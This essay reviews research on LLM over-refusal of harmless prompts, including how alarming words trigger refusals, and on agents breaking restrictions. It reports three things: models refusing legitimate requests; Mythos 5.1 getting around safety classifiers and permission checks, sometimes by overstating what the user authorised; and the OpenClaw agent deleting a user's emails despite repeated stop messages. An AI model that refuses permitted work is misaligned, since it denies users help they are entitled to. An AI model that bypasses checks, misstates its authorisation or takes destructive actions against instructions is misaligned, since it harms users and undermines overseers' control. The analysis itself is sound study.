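Current models rarely refuse the harmless prompts in older tests, but they refuse many more in newer ones. *Door-in-the-Face Requests and Refusal Behaviour in Large Language Models* (Jordan, 2026) tested six commercial models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google in August 2026. The models refused 0.4 to 2.8% of the prompts in XSTest, a hand-written set of safe questions with unsafe-looking words, but 15.2 to 45.2% of the harmless prompts in a newer set called FalseReject. Refusal rates are even higher in some specialised areas. In *RefusalBench* (2026), a test of biology requests, three models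 refused more than half of the prompts written as legitimate research. GPT-5.5 refused 57.9% of the legitimate requests and 51.9% of the borderline ones, so its refusals did not increase with the risk.

A sensitive topic, rather than a single word, could have caused the refusals counted in these rates. *Which Words a Model Fears* (Zhang, Zandsalimy and Sushmita, 2026) isolated the effect of individual words in eight open models. One test added an unrelated word to the end of each of 20 harmless prompts that Qwen3.5-4B almost never refused. Sexual terms, slurs and words for violent crimes had the strongest effect. The ten distinct words with the highest scores in an earlier scan raised the refusal rate by 37 percentage points compared with neutral words.

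In 98.6% of the refusals, the model treated the added word as part of the user's request. That is a poor reading of a prompt with a stray word at the end, but a person might also wonder why the word was there. Zhang and colleagues counted a reply as a refusal even if it declined one thing and then helped with the rest, so some of these users may have received their answer.

In a separate test on harmful requests that the model did not always refuse, one alarming word raised refusals by 32 points when it came at the start of the prompt, 18 in the middle and 30 at the end. If the model had settled on an interpretation from the opening words, a word at the end should have had much less effect than one at the start.

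The effect also comes late in the layers. At the alarming word, the model's states mostly reflected which word it was and barely predicted a refusal. Just before the reply, different alarming words shifted the states in much the same way, and the size of that shift predicted refusals. Late feed-forward networks produced 73% of the shift, while attention directly to the word produced about 1%. Zhang and colleagues traced this only in Qwen3.5-4B, but it resembles the late competition that other researchers found when models failed to apply a "not".

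### Does a shallow gist explain both errors?

A model that keeps only the gist of a prompt could register the striking words without working out how the other words limit them. It could then miss the prohibition in "Do not mention the merger", or miss that "How do I kill a Python process?" is about software.

The gist alone doesn't determine what the model does, though. The model mentions the merger in one case and refuses in the other because training has linked the words in each case with a different response. The explanation therefore needs a strong learned response as well as a shallow reading. But that learned response might produce both errors on its own, by outweighing context that the model has read correctly.

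Excessive caution is another possible cause of refusals, and it makes a different prediction. Suppose a model estimates the risk r of each request and refuses when

r > c,

where c is the level of risk it tolerates. Lowering c makes the model refuse more harmful requests and more harmless ones. A shallower reading makes the estimate r less accurate, so at the same c the model refuses more harmless requests and also answers more harmful ones. If models differed mainly in how well they read, those that were better at refusing harmful requests would also refuse fewer harmless ones.

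*SSP-Bench* (2026) found the opposite. The tested models that refused more harmful prompts also tended to refuse more harmless ones, with a rank correlation of 0.84. Models in the Qwen 3.5 family scored 98 to 99% on safety but answered only 78 to 84% of the harmless prompts. Differences between models therefore seem to come mostly from different thresholds for refusing. Shallow reading could still add errors in every model, whatever its threshold.

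Developers sometimes choose such caution deliberately, both in the model and in separate safeguards around it. Anthropic's *System Card* (September 2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, two versions of one model, reported that the model rarely refused harmless requests on sensitive topics. But Fable 5.1 also has separate classifiers that block risky exchanges, and Anthropic set them with a wide safety margin, knowing that they would block some harmless uses. A user whose request is blocked may blame the model for misreading it, even though the model would have answered.

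Researchers could test the gist explanation by applying CORE-100's paired scoring to pairs of requests that share an alarming word, where the rest of the sentence makes only one of them safe. A model that kept only the gist would refuse both requests almost equally often, while a cautious model that reads well would still refuse the dangerous one far more often.

### Restrictions that agents work around or lose

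An agent that does something its user has forbidden may have misread the restriction, or it may have registered the restriction and worked around it. Anthropic reports that its internal monitoring caught Mythos 5.1 getting around safety classifiers or faulty permission checks in fewer than 0.01% of monitored completions, sometimes by overstating what the user had authorised. In these cases, the model was trying to finish the user's task, not pursuing a goal of its own.

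An agent that claims more permission than it was given has probably registered that it needs permission. In the same assessment, Mythos 5.1 was less likely than earlier models to ignore explicit constraints, so a model can get better at following constraints and still occasionally work around one.

The restriction may also have disappeared from the agent's context, as Summer Yue believes happened when OpenClaw deleted her emails. Yue, who works on AI alignment at Meta, had used the same workflow on a test inbox for weeks without trouble, according to Fortune (2026). If she is right, the agent read her instruction to wait correctly until compaction removed it.

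The cause isn't fully settled. Windows Central's *Meta's safety director handed OpenClaw AI agents the keys to her emails* reports that another user suspected leftover instructions to be proactive. Yue replied that she had deleted all she could find but might have missed something. If one remained, the agent may still have had an instruction to act after losing the one to wait.

Compaction also doesn't explain why Yue's later messages failed to stop the agent. The screenshot that Willison describes shows her writing "Do not do that" at 6:01 pm, "Stop don't do anything" a minute later and "STOP OPENCLAW" at 6:03, while the agent went on deleting. She sent these short, explicit prohibitions after the earlier instruction had been lost. The agent may have read them and carried on, or the software may not have passed them to the model until it finished what it was doing. The screenshot doesn't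 show which happened, but a record of the exact text the model received before each deletion could.
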